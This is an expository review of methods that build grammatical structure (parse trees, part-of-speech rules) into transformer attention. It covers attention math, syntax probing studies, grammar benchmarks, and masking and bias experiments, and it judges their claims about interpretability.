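# Building Linguistic Structure into Transformer Attention, and What It Offers for Interpretability

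## Attention, grammar and the idea of a hybrid model

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. Developers write no grammar into a transformer, so whatever it does with subjects, verbs and clauses comes from examples. A smaller line of research supplies the grammar directly. Researchers run a sentence through a program that labels and diagrams it, then let the diagram influence which words the transformer connects. The result is a hybrid of a learned network and a symbolic description of language. Researchers hope these hybrids will predict language at least as well as ordinary transformers and be easier for people to interpret. Most papers in the area measure how well the hybrids predict language but assert that they are easier to interpret without testing it.

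### How attention works

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens. Many tokens are whole words, but a word can also be split into pieces. For example, *talked* can become *talk* and *ed*, according to MIT's course notes chapter *Transformers* (2024). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The stack usually has 12 to 96 layers or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Transformers* (2025). Most of the computation in a layer processes each token separately. Attention is the step in which a token's vector takes in information from the other tokens.

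Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced both the transformer and the form of attention that it uses. The basic unit is the attention head. A head has three learned matrices, and multiplying a token's vector by each of them gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head takes that token's query and computes its dot product with the key of every token it may draw on. The dot product is a single number, large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing it by the square root of d, the number of entries in a query or key, gives the attention score. A function named softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which leaves positive shares that sum to 1. These shares are the attention weights. Last, the head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. With the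 queries, keys and values of all the tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation fits on one line:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot products by the square root of d because they suspected that large values would push the softmax into regions where its gradients are extremely small.

Suppose a head is updating *rattle* in the sentence *The keys to the cabinet rattle* (these are metal keys, not key vectors). Its scores are 2 for *keys*, 1 for *cabinet* and 0 for each of the other four words, including *rattle* itself. The softmax turns these into attention weights of about 0.52 for *keys*, 0.19 for *cabinet* and 0.07 for each of the rest. The new information for *rattle* therefore comes mostly from the value vector of *keys*, the verb's subject.

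Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, eight in the original model. Each head has its own matrices, and a further matrix combines their outputs. A method for injecting grammar can therefore modify one head and leave the others unchanged.

Many language models work from left to right, so their attention heads must not use later words. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their attention weights zero. A left-to-right model therefore has to choose between *rattle* and *rattles* at the position of *cabinet*, before it can attend from the verb. Models in the BERT family read the whole sentence at once and do not have this restriction.

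The word "weight" is ambiguous in this literature. An attention weight is a share, like the 0.52 above, that the head computes afresh for every input. The entries of the matrices that produce queries, keys and values are also commonly called "weights", but they stay fixed after training. Jurafsky and Martin use the word in both senses in the same chapter. "Adjusting the weights" of a language model can thus mean retraining it, or overriding where one head attends in one sentence without changing any learned number. It is safer to call the learned numbers parameters and to keep "weight" for attention. The two are still related, since constraining attention weights during training leads to different parameters.

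### One sentence and its parses

*The keys to the cabinet rattle* is a variant of *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, a standard example that linguists use to study agreement. The verb has to match the plural *keys*, although the singular *cabinet* comes right before the verb.

The simplest grammatical description gives each word a part-of-speech tag. UWM's *Grammars and Syntactic Processing*, a university textbook, names the Penn Treebank and Universal Dependencies tag sets as the two in common use. Universal Dependencies tags both *keys* and *cabinet* as NOUN, while the Penn set tags *keys* as NNS for plural and *cabinet* as NN for singular, so only the Penn tags include the number information needed to choose the verb's form.

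A constituency tree groups the words into nested phrases. In bracket notation, with S for sentence, NP for noun phrase, PP for prepositional phrase and VP for verb phrase:

(S (NP (NP The keys) (PP to (NP the cabinet))) (VP rattle))

The brackets put *cabinet* inside a phrase that is itself inside the subject, and *rattle* outside it.

A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, called its head word (unrelated to an attention head), and labels the link. It has no phrases. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Dependency Parsing*, state the constraints: one word is the root and has no head word, every other word has exactly one head word, and a single path leads from the root to each word.

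| Word | Tag | Head word | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | DET | keys | det (determiner) |
| keys | NOUN | rattle | nsubj (subject) |
| to | ADP | cabinet | case (preposition) |
| the | DET | cabinet | det (determiner) |
| cabinet | NOUN | keys | nmod (modifier of a noun) |
| rattle | VERB | none | root |

Three words separate *keys* from *rattle* in the sentence, but in the tree the two are one link apart, and *cabinet* is two links from the verb. This format appeals to people who work on attention because a dependency tree is a list of word pairs, and attention is a table of numbers for token pairs.

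A semantic dependency graph records who does what, and it allows a word to have more than one head. In *The guard wants to leave*, the guard does both the wanting and the leaving. A semantic graph therefore links *guard* to both verbs, whereas a dependency tree attaches it only to *wants*. In schemes that treat a preposition as a relation between two things, *keys* in the earlier sentence also has two heads, *rattle* and *to*.

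A program called a parser produces such structures. It learns from treebanks, which are collections of sentences whose trees people have drawn or corrected by hand. Some of its mistakes come from real ambiguity. In *I saw a girl with a telescope*, an example from Georgetown University lecture slides, the girl may have the telescope, or the speaker may have used it to see her. Other mistakes come from how the parser works. Jurafsky and Martin describe a fast type that commits to one action at a time and never backtracks, so an early mistake stays in the tree. In the running sentence, a parser could take *rattle* for a noun, as in "a cabinet rattle", which would leave the sentence without a verb. Parsers also make more errors on text unlike their treebank. In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) used an off-the-shelf parser trained on news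 to produce trees for 1.47 million BBC News articles. At that scale nobody corrects the trees by hand, so the hybrid model receives the parser's mistakes along with its correct trees.

The designer also has to convert the parser's links between words into links between tokens, because attention connects tokens. If the model's vocabulary splits *rattle* into *ratt* and *le*, the designer has to decide whether the link from *keys* goes to both pieces or only to the first, and how the two pieces relate to each other.

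### Symbols inside the network or beside it

Neuro-symbolic AI is the general name for methods that combine neural networks, which learn from data, with explicit symbols and rules. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration (2026)* includes logical reasoning in its definition, and some researchers require it. In *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, De Smet and De Raedt (2025) define neuro-symbolic inference as a sum (in general an integral) over possible states of affairs. Each state contributes the product of two numbers, one for whether it satisfies a logical formula and one for the degree of belief the model, typically a neural network, assigns to it. A transformer with a parse tree in its attention does not compute such a sum. The tree is symbolic, but no program deduces anything from it, so the model counts as neuro-symbolic only in the looser usage, which De Smet and De Raedt acknowledge is widespread.

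Shalom Lappin's *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI* (2025) divides hybrids in the looser sense into two kinds, injective and federative. An injective hybrid puts symbolic information inside the neural network. Lappin lists three ways to do this: changing the network's architecture, training it to imitate the output of a symbolic system (knowledge distillation), and inserting symbolic markers into its training data. One of Lappin's examples is Syntax-BERT, which builds syntax trees into BERT's attention. A federative hybrid keeps the neural and symbolic parts separate and connects them through an interface. In one such system, a neural network labels the contents of images, and a logic program learns rules from the labels, such as what makes a Sudoku grid valid. In another, a language model rewrites an optimisation problem as code and passes it to a conventional solver.

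Models with grammar in their attention are injective, the class that Lappin thinks has brought only small gains in performance. The difference between injective and federative hybrids also matters for interpretability. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that an explicit symbolic component can be inspected while the system runs, although it does not explain how the neural part arrived at its symbols. A person can therefore read the symbolic part of a federative hybrid's computation, but an injective hybrid has no separate symbolic part. It takes in a parse, which its neural computation may or may not follow.

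Grammar can enter a transformer at several points:

- At the attention score, a hard mask can rule out word pairs that the parse does not link, or a soft bias can add to the scores of favoured pairs (adding 1 to the score of *keys* in the example above lifts its attention weight from 0.52 to 0.75).
- In the training loss, the quantity that training reduces, an extra term can penalise a head whose attention weights stray from the parse.
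- In the token sequence, brackets like those of the constituency tree can stand among the words, so that the model predicts sentence and tree together, as the syntactic language models of Wang and colleagues do.
- In a side branch, an additional module can encode the parse and add the result to the vectors of a transformer that is already trained.

Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging a network to comply with a rule and enforcing the rule. A loss term or a soft bias only encourages compliance. A hard mask enforces a rule, but only the rule that certain tokens exchange no information within a certain head, which does not guarantee that the model's output is grammatical.

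### Perplexity, BLiMP and SG

Experiments on these hybrids often use three measures. All three are based only on the probabilities a model assigns to words, so they measure performance but not interpretability.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text; lower is better. For a text of N words it is the joint probability of the words raised to the power −1/N:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=p(w_1,\dots,w_N)^{-1/N}$$

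Suppose a model gives the six words of *The keys to the cabinet rattle*, each in its context, the probabilities 0.1, 0.001, 0.1, 0.5, 0.01 and 0.0002. Their product is 10⁻¹¹ and the perplexity is about 68, equivalent to a uniform choice among 68 words at each step. Suppose it also gives the ungrammatical *rattles* a probability of 0.0004, twice that of *rattle*. The model then has the agreement wrong, but its perplexity on this sentence is still about 68 because the formula uses only the probabilities of the words that occur.

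Syntactic language models add a further complication, because the probability of a sentence is a sum over all its possible parses. Wang and colleagues sum over at most 300 candidate parses per sentence. The resulting probability can only be too low, which puts the syntactic models at a slight disadvantage when perplexities are compared.

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) uses templates to generate pairs of English sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as *The cats annoy Tim* and *The cats annoys Tim*. A model passes an item if it gives the whole grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The benchmark has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering twelve areas of grammar. Individual people agreed with the intended answer 88.6% of the time, and the majority vote of about twenty people agreed with it 96.4% of the time. A model that uses only counts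 of sequences of up to five words scored 61.2%, so a score in the low sixties is weak evidence that a model has learned grammar.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition (2023)* criticizes the sentences generated from the templates for low structural diversity and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had acknowledged that some sentences are odd (*Sam ran around some glaciers*) but argued that both members of a pair are equally odd, so the difference in probability still reflects grammar. This answers the complaint about meaning but not the one about structural diversity.

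SG, short for syntactic generalization, is stricter about what counts as a pass. In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) assembled 34 test suites, most with 20 to 30 items, and compared probabilities at the critical word or phrase instead of over the whole sentence. In one item, the model must assign a higher probability to *knows* than to *know* after *The farmer near the clerks*, and the reverse after *The farmers near the clerk*. It passes only if it gets both right, so a model that always prefers plural verbs, or that matches the verb to the nearest noun, fails the item. The SG score is the average accuracy over the suites, and chance is about 25%. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models for Human Real-Time Comprehension* (2020) uses the same score and gives the same reason for the design, which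 is to prevent models from scoring well with simple heuristics.

A model with better perplexity can have a worse SG score. Hu and colleagues trained several kinds of model on the same news text, including an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in sequence, and a recurrent neural network grammar, which predicts a sentence together with its constituency tree. On the largest corpus, 42 million tokens, the LSTM had better perplexity than the grammar-based model (57 versus 70, where lower is better). But the grammar-based model did clearly better on the SG suites across the four corpus sizes.

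## What trained attention heads already track

Soon after BERT appeared, researchers began comparing treebank parses with the internals of transformers trained on text alone, and they found a good deal of grammar in the models. These results count against one argument for injecting grammar, which assumes that an ordinary transformer has none or keeps it in a form nobody can read.

### Matching heads to grammatical relations

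In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined all 144 attention heads in the smaller version of BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They treated each head as a parser that needs no training. The head's prediction for a word is the other word that gets the largest attention weight. In *The keys to the cabinet rattle*, a head that tracks subjects should put its largest weight on *rattle* when it updates *keys*. When BERT's vocabulary splits a word into pieces, they summed the attention weights to the pieces and averaged the weights from them. They then compared the predictions with dependency trees for Wall Street Journal text.

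Some relations are easy to guess from position. For example, *the* usually comes just before its noun. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as one place to the right, using the distance that worked best for each relation.

| Relation | Best head, % correct | Best fixed-distance rule, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner of a noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
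| Direct object of a verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Auxiliary of a passive verb | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject of a verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

One of BERT's attention heads clearly tracks direct objects. The best head for subjects, which determine whether a verb is *rattle* or *rattles*, is much less reliable, and no single head comes close to capturing a whole syntax tree.

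Much of the heads' attention also goes to a marker with no grammatical role, which BERT's input format places at the end of each text. In layers 6 to 10, the marker receives more than half of the attention. In the direct-object head, words that are not nouns mostly attend to it. Clark and colleagues estimated that changing the attention to the marker hardly alters BERT's output, and they suspect that a head attends there when its relation does not apply. If so, a designer who restricts a head to grammatical links may also have to let it attend to a similar marker when no link applies.

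To measure how much syntax the attention heads capture together, Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier that predicts each word's syntactic head from a weighted combination of all the heads' attention weights. It was correct for 61% of words, and for 77% when it could also use fixed word vectors. A classifier given word vectors and the distances between words, but no attention, reached 58%. With attention from a BERT whose parameters were mostly random, the score was 30%, so the information comes from BERT's training. Clark and colleagues concluded that the syntax-aware attention other researchers were proposing to build already exists in BERT to some extent. They studied only what the heads had learned, not the disputed question of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions.

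### Recovering trees from hidden states

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, studied hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. A probe is a small model trained to read a particular kind of information from another model's vectors without changing that model. Their probe tests whether distances between vectors match distances in the dependency tree.

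The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them, so in the running sentence the second *the* is at distance 3 from *rattle*. A full table of these distances determines the tree, apart from the direction of the links, because every pair at distance 1 is a link. The probe is a single matrix B that transforms the hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$ of two words. Training adjusts B until the squared distance between the transformed vectors is as close as possible to the tree distance $d_T$, over all pairs of words in a treebank:

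$$\min_B \sum_{\text{sentences}} \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(i,j)-\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\,\Big|$$

Here n is the length of the sentence. The predicted distances for a new sentence are never exactly 1 or 2, so Hewitt and Manning connect all its words using the set of links with the smallest total predicted distance, then count how many of the true links are in that set.

The probe recovered 82.5% of the links from the larger version of BERT, compared with 48.9% for linking each word to its neighbour. Because the probe learns from parsed sentences, it might be doing the parsing itself. To check this, Hewitt and Manning trained the same probe on word vectors that had passed through an untrained recurrent layer, and it recovered only 59.8%. They also found that it was enough for B to project BERT's 1,024-number vectors down to 64 or 128 numbers, which suggests that the tree takes up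 a small part of the space.

However, the 82.5% depends on the probe as well as on BERT. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, a conventional parser of the same small size, reading the same kind of vectors, scored 11.1 points higher than the structural probe in English. Hewitt warns in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, his account of the method, that a probe only shows whether a model encodes something in a way the probe can extract. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that it is still unclear whether such probes detect abstract syntax or cues that correlate with it, such as the distance between two words in the sentence.

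### When attention comes to match a parse

Hewitt and Manning needed a trained matrix to recover the syntax tree. In *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tried to read whole trees directly from single heads of multilingual BERT, in 18 languages. They scored each pair of words by multiplying the attention weights in the two directions, so a pair scores high when each word attends to the other. They then took the tree with the highest total score. In English, the best head recovered 47% of the links, compared with 36% from linking each word to its neighbour. The best head beat that baseline in every language, but by only one percentage point in French, Italian and Chinese.

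They then attached a parser to the model, trained the two together on dependency trees, and examined the attention heads again. The best English head now recovered 71% of the links, and the best Czech head went from 53% to 78%. The training loss was calculated only from the parser's output, but the attention weights still came to match the trees more closely. Ravishankar and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on two classification tasks had no such effect, so the training task probably has to be about grammar. Even with training on dependency trees, French rose only from 41% to 45%, Turkish stayed at 55%, and Chinese fell from 42% to 38%. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they come from the same sentences the model was fine-tuned on.

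Ravishankar and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with most of the model frozen. Updating only the matrices that produce queries gave 66% in English, and updating only those that produce values gave 64%. Values are not used to compute the attention weights of their own layer, but they change the vectors that later layers receive, so where a head attends depends on the layers below it as well as on its own queries and keys.

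### The wider literature

BERT is one model, and most of these experiments used one language. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, published up to July 2025. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information. Of 140 mechanistic studies, which examine components such as heads and neurons, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. The true rates are probably lower, because journals and conferences publish positive results more readily than negative ones, but only a great many unpublished failures would overturn the general finding.

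The review also found that models are weaker on several phenomena in which grammar interacts with meaning, among them quantifiers, the reference of pronouns, and words like *ever* that need a negative context. Median accuracy on BLiMP was below 75% for these phenomena, but above 85% for every kind of agreement. A designer trying to improve on an ordinary transformer might therefore do better with the semantic dependency graphs described earlier than with another source of information about agreement. Larger models and models trained on more text generally scored higher.

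This literature is lopsided. English is the only language in 69% of the articles, and BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results. Only 19% of the studies change something inside the model and observe the effect on its output. Graichen and colleagues describe one such study, by Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), of Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Steering its activations on Spanish sentences towards those on English sentences flipped the grammatical number of the verb it predicted. The other 81% of studies only observe the model, which leaves open whether it uses the grammar they find.

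### Encoding and use

A model encodes a parse if someone can compute the parse from the model's vectors, and it uses the parse if changing that information would change its predictions. A model can encode a parse without using it, because a vector of a thousand numbers can hold a lot of information that later layers don't use.

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether a model's encoding of syntax at least predicts its behaviour. They trained three kinds of syntax probe, including the structural probe, on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They applied the probes to the grammatical sentence of every BLiMP pair and checked whether models with better probe scores also chose the grammatical sentence more often. A model with better vectors overall might do well on both measures, so they added a control probe that predicts how similar two words of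 the same part of speech are, a task that doesn't involve sentence structure.

Across the whole benchmark, the structural probe's score accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models, which was not statistically significant. The score of a probe that predicts each word's head word accounted for none. Agarwal and colleagues also tested the 13 areas of grammar separately and found a significant relationship only for anaphor agreement (*themselves* or *herself*), and only with two of the three probes. They distrust even that result because the control probe's score predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, an aspect of grammar that the control should not capture.

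With only 32 models, a regression could miss a moderate relationship. A second comparison uses individual sentences, so it depends less on the number of models. Agarwal and colleagues took four difficult BLiMP test sets and checked whether the structural probe found the one link that matters, such as the one from subject to verb, and whether the model then chose the right sentence. In three of the four sets, for most models, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses would.

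The models may still use syntax when they choose a verb. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the models, and a model could rely on syntax in a form that these probes miss. But a good probe score is poor evidence that a model will get the grammar right. The review by Graichen and colleagues supports this, since probing studies succeed about equally often across areas of grammar, while the models' behaviour differs a lot between them.

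*Derivational Probing* (2025) tried to connect the two by looking at the layer at which a structure appears. In BERT, small phrases such as *the cabinet* become readable in lower layers, and the links between the main verb and its dependents in higher ones. In GPT-2, which reads left to right, both appear at about the same depth. The study then compared sentences where BERT got agreement right with those where it failed. The smaller BERT tended to fail when the main-verb links formed in early layers, and the larger one when they formed in late layers. The study infers that the best depth is somewhere in between, but the evidence is weak because the two models made only 16 and 17 errors in 1,000 items.

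### Learning hierarchy without trees

Probes describe a finished model. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, studied how a transformer comes to prefer grammatical structure in the first place, given that nothing in its architecture favours trees. They trained small transformers from scratch on artificial sentences that fit two different rules. One task turns statements into questions: *My walrus does move the dogs that do wait* becomes *Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?* A model could learn to move the main verb's auxiliary, which requires the structure of the sentence, or simply to move the first auxiliary. Both rules work on all the training examples. They come apart on *My walrus who doesn't sing does move*, where the second rule produces *Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?*

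Earlier researchers had found that transformers learn the wrong rule here, and that recurrent networks needed parses as input to learn the right one. Ahuja and colleagues traced the difference to the training objective. They compared five objectives on five tasks, and only ordinary language modelling, which predicts every word of the statement and the question, led to the structural rule on all of them. Objectives that scored only the answer often failed. The models learned the structural rule late in training, long after they had mastered the ambiguous examples, and they did not learn it reliably. On English questions and one verb-agreement task, accuracy averaged about 75% over five runs, with some runs reaching 100%.

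The wrong rule stayed in the network alongside the structural one for most of training. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained model that scored 30% on the unambiguous test sentences and switched off selected attention heads. Switching off one set raised the score to 100%, and switching off another lowered it to 0%, so the model contained heads that implemented each rule. But when the researchers added 10,000 sentences that fit only the structural rule to the 100,000 ambiguous ones, the model generalized perfectly after a few thousand steps, and they could no longer find any set of heads that followed the wrong rule.

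Variety in the data mattered too. For an agreement task, Ahuja and colleagues wrote one grammar for the structural rule and one for the word-order rule. The structural grammar was more compact when covering 120 sentence patterns, with 38 rules against 63. For only 12 patterns, the two were about the same size, at 21 and 22 rules. Transformers trained on the 120 patterns learned the structural rule, while those trained on the 12 showed no preference. Both groups saw 50,000 sentences, so the difference came from variety. The models were tiny and the sentences artificial, and the thresholds for real text are surely different.

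Transformers can already learn some of the structure that an injected parse would supply. Injecting it could still reduce the training data they need, by doing early and reliably what the 10,000 unambiguous sentences did in Ahuja's experiment. The gain should be largest where text is scarce or lacks variety. An injected parse could also make the grammar explicit, because the designer of a hybrid knows which head received which links, whereas in BERT the relations are scattered over heads in different layers and finding them takes a treebank.

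## Masks and biases that steer attention by grammar

The most direct way to inject grammar is to change a head's attention scores just before the softmax. The designer builds a table M with one number for every pair of tokens and adds it to the scores:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}+M\right)V$$

The entry in row i and column j applies when the head updates token i and may draw on token j. Hard masks and soft biases differ only in the numbers that go into M:

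$$M^{\text{hard}}_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the grammar allows the pair}\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad M^{\text{soft}}_{ij}=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the grammar favours the pair}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Adding minus infinity to a pair's score makes its attention weight zero, which is how left-to-right models block attention to later words. Adding a bias of α multiplies the pair's exponentiated score by $e^{\alpha}$. Programs usually use a large negative number such as −10,000 instead of minus infinity, which has the same effect as long as every token can attend to at least one token, including itself.

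Suppose a head is updating *rattle* in *The keys to the cabinet rattle*, and it scores *keys* at 1 and *cabinet* at 2. Ignoring the other words, the attention weight on *keys* is $e^{1}/(e^{1}+e^{2})$, or 0.27, so most of the weight goes to the wrong noun. The table shows what happens if the grammar favours *keys*, and what happens if the head scores *cabinet* much higher.

| Change to the scores | Weight on *keys* when *cabinet* scores 2 | Weight on *keys* when *cabinet* scores 8 |
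|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.001 |
| Soft bias of 2 | 0.73 | 0.007 |
| Soft bias of 5 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Hard mask on *cabinet* | 1 | 1 |

A large enough score overrides any soft bias, but no score overrides a hard mask.

Some papers multiply the scores by M instead of adding it. The survey *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) gives both versions and warns that multiplying by zero does not remove a pair, because a score of zero still gets some attention. In the example, *cabinet* still has a weight of 0.27 after its score is multiplied by zero. If its score had been negative, multiplying by zero would have raised its weight. Multiplying after the exponential avoids both problems. *Syntax-guided Localized Self-attention by Constituency Syntactic Distance* (2022) does this, using a number between 0 and 1 for each exponentiated score to suppress words outside the local phrase without cutting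 them off. This is equivalent to adding the number's logarithm to the score, so it is a soft bias with negative values.

### Tags and trees

The example assumed that the grammar favours *keys* over *cabinet*, but a rule about parts of speech cannot make that distinction. The rule "verbs attend to nouns" allows both words, so a hard mask removes neither, a soft bias raises both scores equally, and the weight on *keys* stays at 0.27. The more detailed Penn tags would separate the two words here, but not in *The keys to the cabinets rattle*, where both nouns are plural.

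A dependency tree can determine which pairs of words may attend to each other. The usual rule, as *Introduction to Transformers* gives it, allows a pair if the path between the two words in the tree has at most a set number of links. With a limit of one link, *rattle* may attend to *keys* and (in most versions) to itself. With a limit of two, it may also attend to *cabinet* and the first *The*.

### A test with part-of-speech rules

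Pratyush (2026), in *Grammatically-Guided Sparse Attention for Efficient and Interpretable Transformers*, tried both kinds of M with part-of-speech rules. The tags come from spaCy, an open-source language toolkit. Where the transformer splits a word, Pratyush uses character positions to trace each piece back to the word and gives it the word's tag, so *ratt* and *le* both count as verbs. The markers that BERT's input format adds to a text get tags of their own. The rules include these:

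| Token being updated | Hard rules: it may attend to | Soft rules: it gets a bonus for |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective or determiner | nouns, names | |
| Verb | nouns, names, pronouns, adverbs | |
| Preposition | nouns, names, pronouns | |
| Adverb | | verbs, adjectives, other adverbs |
| Noun, name or pronoun | | verbs |
| Conjunction | | the kinds of word it usually connects |
| Marker at the start of the text | everything | |

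Every token may also attend to itself. The hard mask adds 0 to pairs covered by a hard rule and −10,000 to all others. The soft mask adds 5 to pairs covered by a soft rule and 0 to all others, including those covered by a hard rule. Pratyush gives hard-rule pairs no bonus because they are always allowed, but the soft mask forbids nothing, so being allowed gives a pair no advantage. As a result, pairs at the core of the grammar, such as a verb and its subject noun, get no bonus when the verb is being updated. The soft mask adds nothing to the score for *rattle* attending to *keys*, but it adds 5 to the scores for *keys* and *cabinet* attending to *rattle*, which multiplies each exponentiated score by about 148. The soft mask is therefore not a relaxed version of the hard one, and comparing them does not isolate the effect of strictness.

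Pratyush fine-tuned a very small BERT (two layers with two heads each) on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

| Model | Accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.8200 | 1,755 |
| Hard mask | 0.8200 | 2,028 (+15.6%) |
| Soft mask | 0.8165 | 2,308 (+31.5%) |

The soft mask's deficit is about three of the 872 validation sentences, well within chance variation. Pratyush concludes that a model does not need full attention for this task. That is probably right, but the experiment is weak evidence that the grammatical rules matter. The hard rules let the start marker attend to every word, and a BERT classifier normally predicts from that marker's vector. The model can therefore use all the sentiment words directly, however the mask restricts attention elsewhere.

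The masks slowed training down, although they were meant to reduce computation. Pratyush attributes this to unoptimized code that builds a new mask for every batch, and expects better code to make computation grow in proportion to the text's length instead of its square. The current code can't reduce the computation in attention itself, because it calculates every score before adding the mask. The expected improvement is also doubtful, because if every verb may attend to every noun, the number of allowed pairs still grows with the square of the length. Allowing only the links in a dependency tree would do better, since a sentence of n words has only n − 1 of them.

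Pratyush's paper has "interpretable" in its title, but it leaves the study of attention visualizations to future work. Pratyush expects them to show grammatically meaningful connections. With a hard mask, they would show such connections regardless of what the model had learned.

Brahma, Zablotskaia and Mimno (2022), in *Breaking BERT*, ran the control that this experiment lacks. They fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT with attention restricted to the links of a dependency tree, and compared this mask with three others containing about as many links. One linked each word to its immediate neighbours, one to words with similar meanings, and one to words chosen at random. They tested the masks on SST-2, CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another). On average, the masks removed about 78% of the word pairs in CoLA and 94% in MNLI.

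The four masks differed surprisingly little in their effect on accuracy. Keeping links between neighbours preserved accuracy best overall, and when there was a difference, random links were most often the worst. Masking reduced accuracy least on SST-2, where Brahma and colleagues note that models that ignore word order already do fairly well. Unchanged accuracy under a grammatical mask, particularly on SST-2, therefore doesn't show that the grammar was responsible. However, they applied the masks to a model trained without them. A model trained with a dependency mask from the start might use it better.

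### Earlier methods based on parse trees

*Syntax-BERT* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) starts from a trained model and uses many masks at once, one for each kind of relation and each distance in the tree. A parent mask links a word to those below it in the tree, and a child mask links it to those above it. A sibling mask, despite its name, links any two words of the same sentence at the given distance. With three relations, distances from 1 to 15, and both dependency and constituency trees, each sentence gets 90 masks. In the dependency tree of the running sentence, the parent mask for distance 1 links *rattle* to *keys*, and the parent mask for distance 2 links *rattle* to *cabinet*.

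Each layer runs its attention once per mask, using the same parameters each time. A further attention step, called topical attention, then combines the 90 results. It uses a learned query for the task, so it can learn, for example, to give close parents more weight than distant siblings. The method adds about 1 million parameters to BERT's 110 million, but it multiplies the attention computation by the number of masks unless the code exploits the many zeros in the masks.

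The main result is a small, fairly consistent gain on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The average score rose from 77.4 to 78.5 for the smaller BERT, and from 86.3 to 86.8 for T5-Large, a stronger model. Bai and colleagues also replaced the tree masks with random ones in the larger BERT. On SST-2, the plain model scored 94.9, the model with tree masks 96.1 and the one with random masks 95.0. On CoLA, the corresponding scores were 60.5, 61.9 and 60.5. The trees seem to matter here, unlike in the experiments of Brahma and colleagues. A likely reason is that Syntax-BERT can draw on many relations, whereas a single mask has to serve every purpose. It is less clear whether the masks fully block attention, because the paper's formula multiplies scores by 0 or 1 before the softmax. Taken literally, this gives forbidden pairs a score of zero, which the softmax still turns into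 some attention.

Bugliarello and Okazaki (2019), in *Enhancing Machine Translation with Dependency-Aware Self-Attention*, used a softer method. When a head updates token t, they multiply its score for each token j by a bell curve centred on the position $p_t$ of t's head word:

$$s'_{tj}=s_{tj}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^{2}}}\,e^{-(j-p_t)^{2}/2\sigma^{2}}$$

With σ set to 1, the factor is 0.40 at the head word, 0.24 one token away, 0.05 two tokens away, and close to zero beyond that. The parse determines where the curve is centred, but distance from the centre is measured in tokens along the sentence, not in steps through the tree. For *keys*, the curve peaks at *rattle* and also favours *cabinet* next to it. *Rattle* is the root and counts as its own head word, so its curve also favours *rattle* and *cabinet*, and does not direct attention to its subject, *keys*.

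The scaling shifts attention only mildly, because a word with a score near zero still gets some attention. If *keys* has a score of 2 for both *rattle* and *The*, the scaled scores are about 0.8 and 0, and *rattle* gets a little over twice the weight of *The*. Even so, the method improved translation in all six main tests, which covered English, German, Turkish and Japanese. The gains were 0.6 to 0.9 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. They were larger for long sentences, but these made up only about 1% of the test data. Adding the curve to the scores instead of multiplying by it also beat the ordinary transformer, but the gain was 0.2 points smaller. The method worked best in the first layer, where the vectors do not yet contain any context.

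### When the parser is wrong

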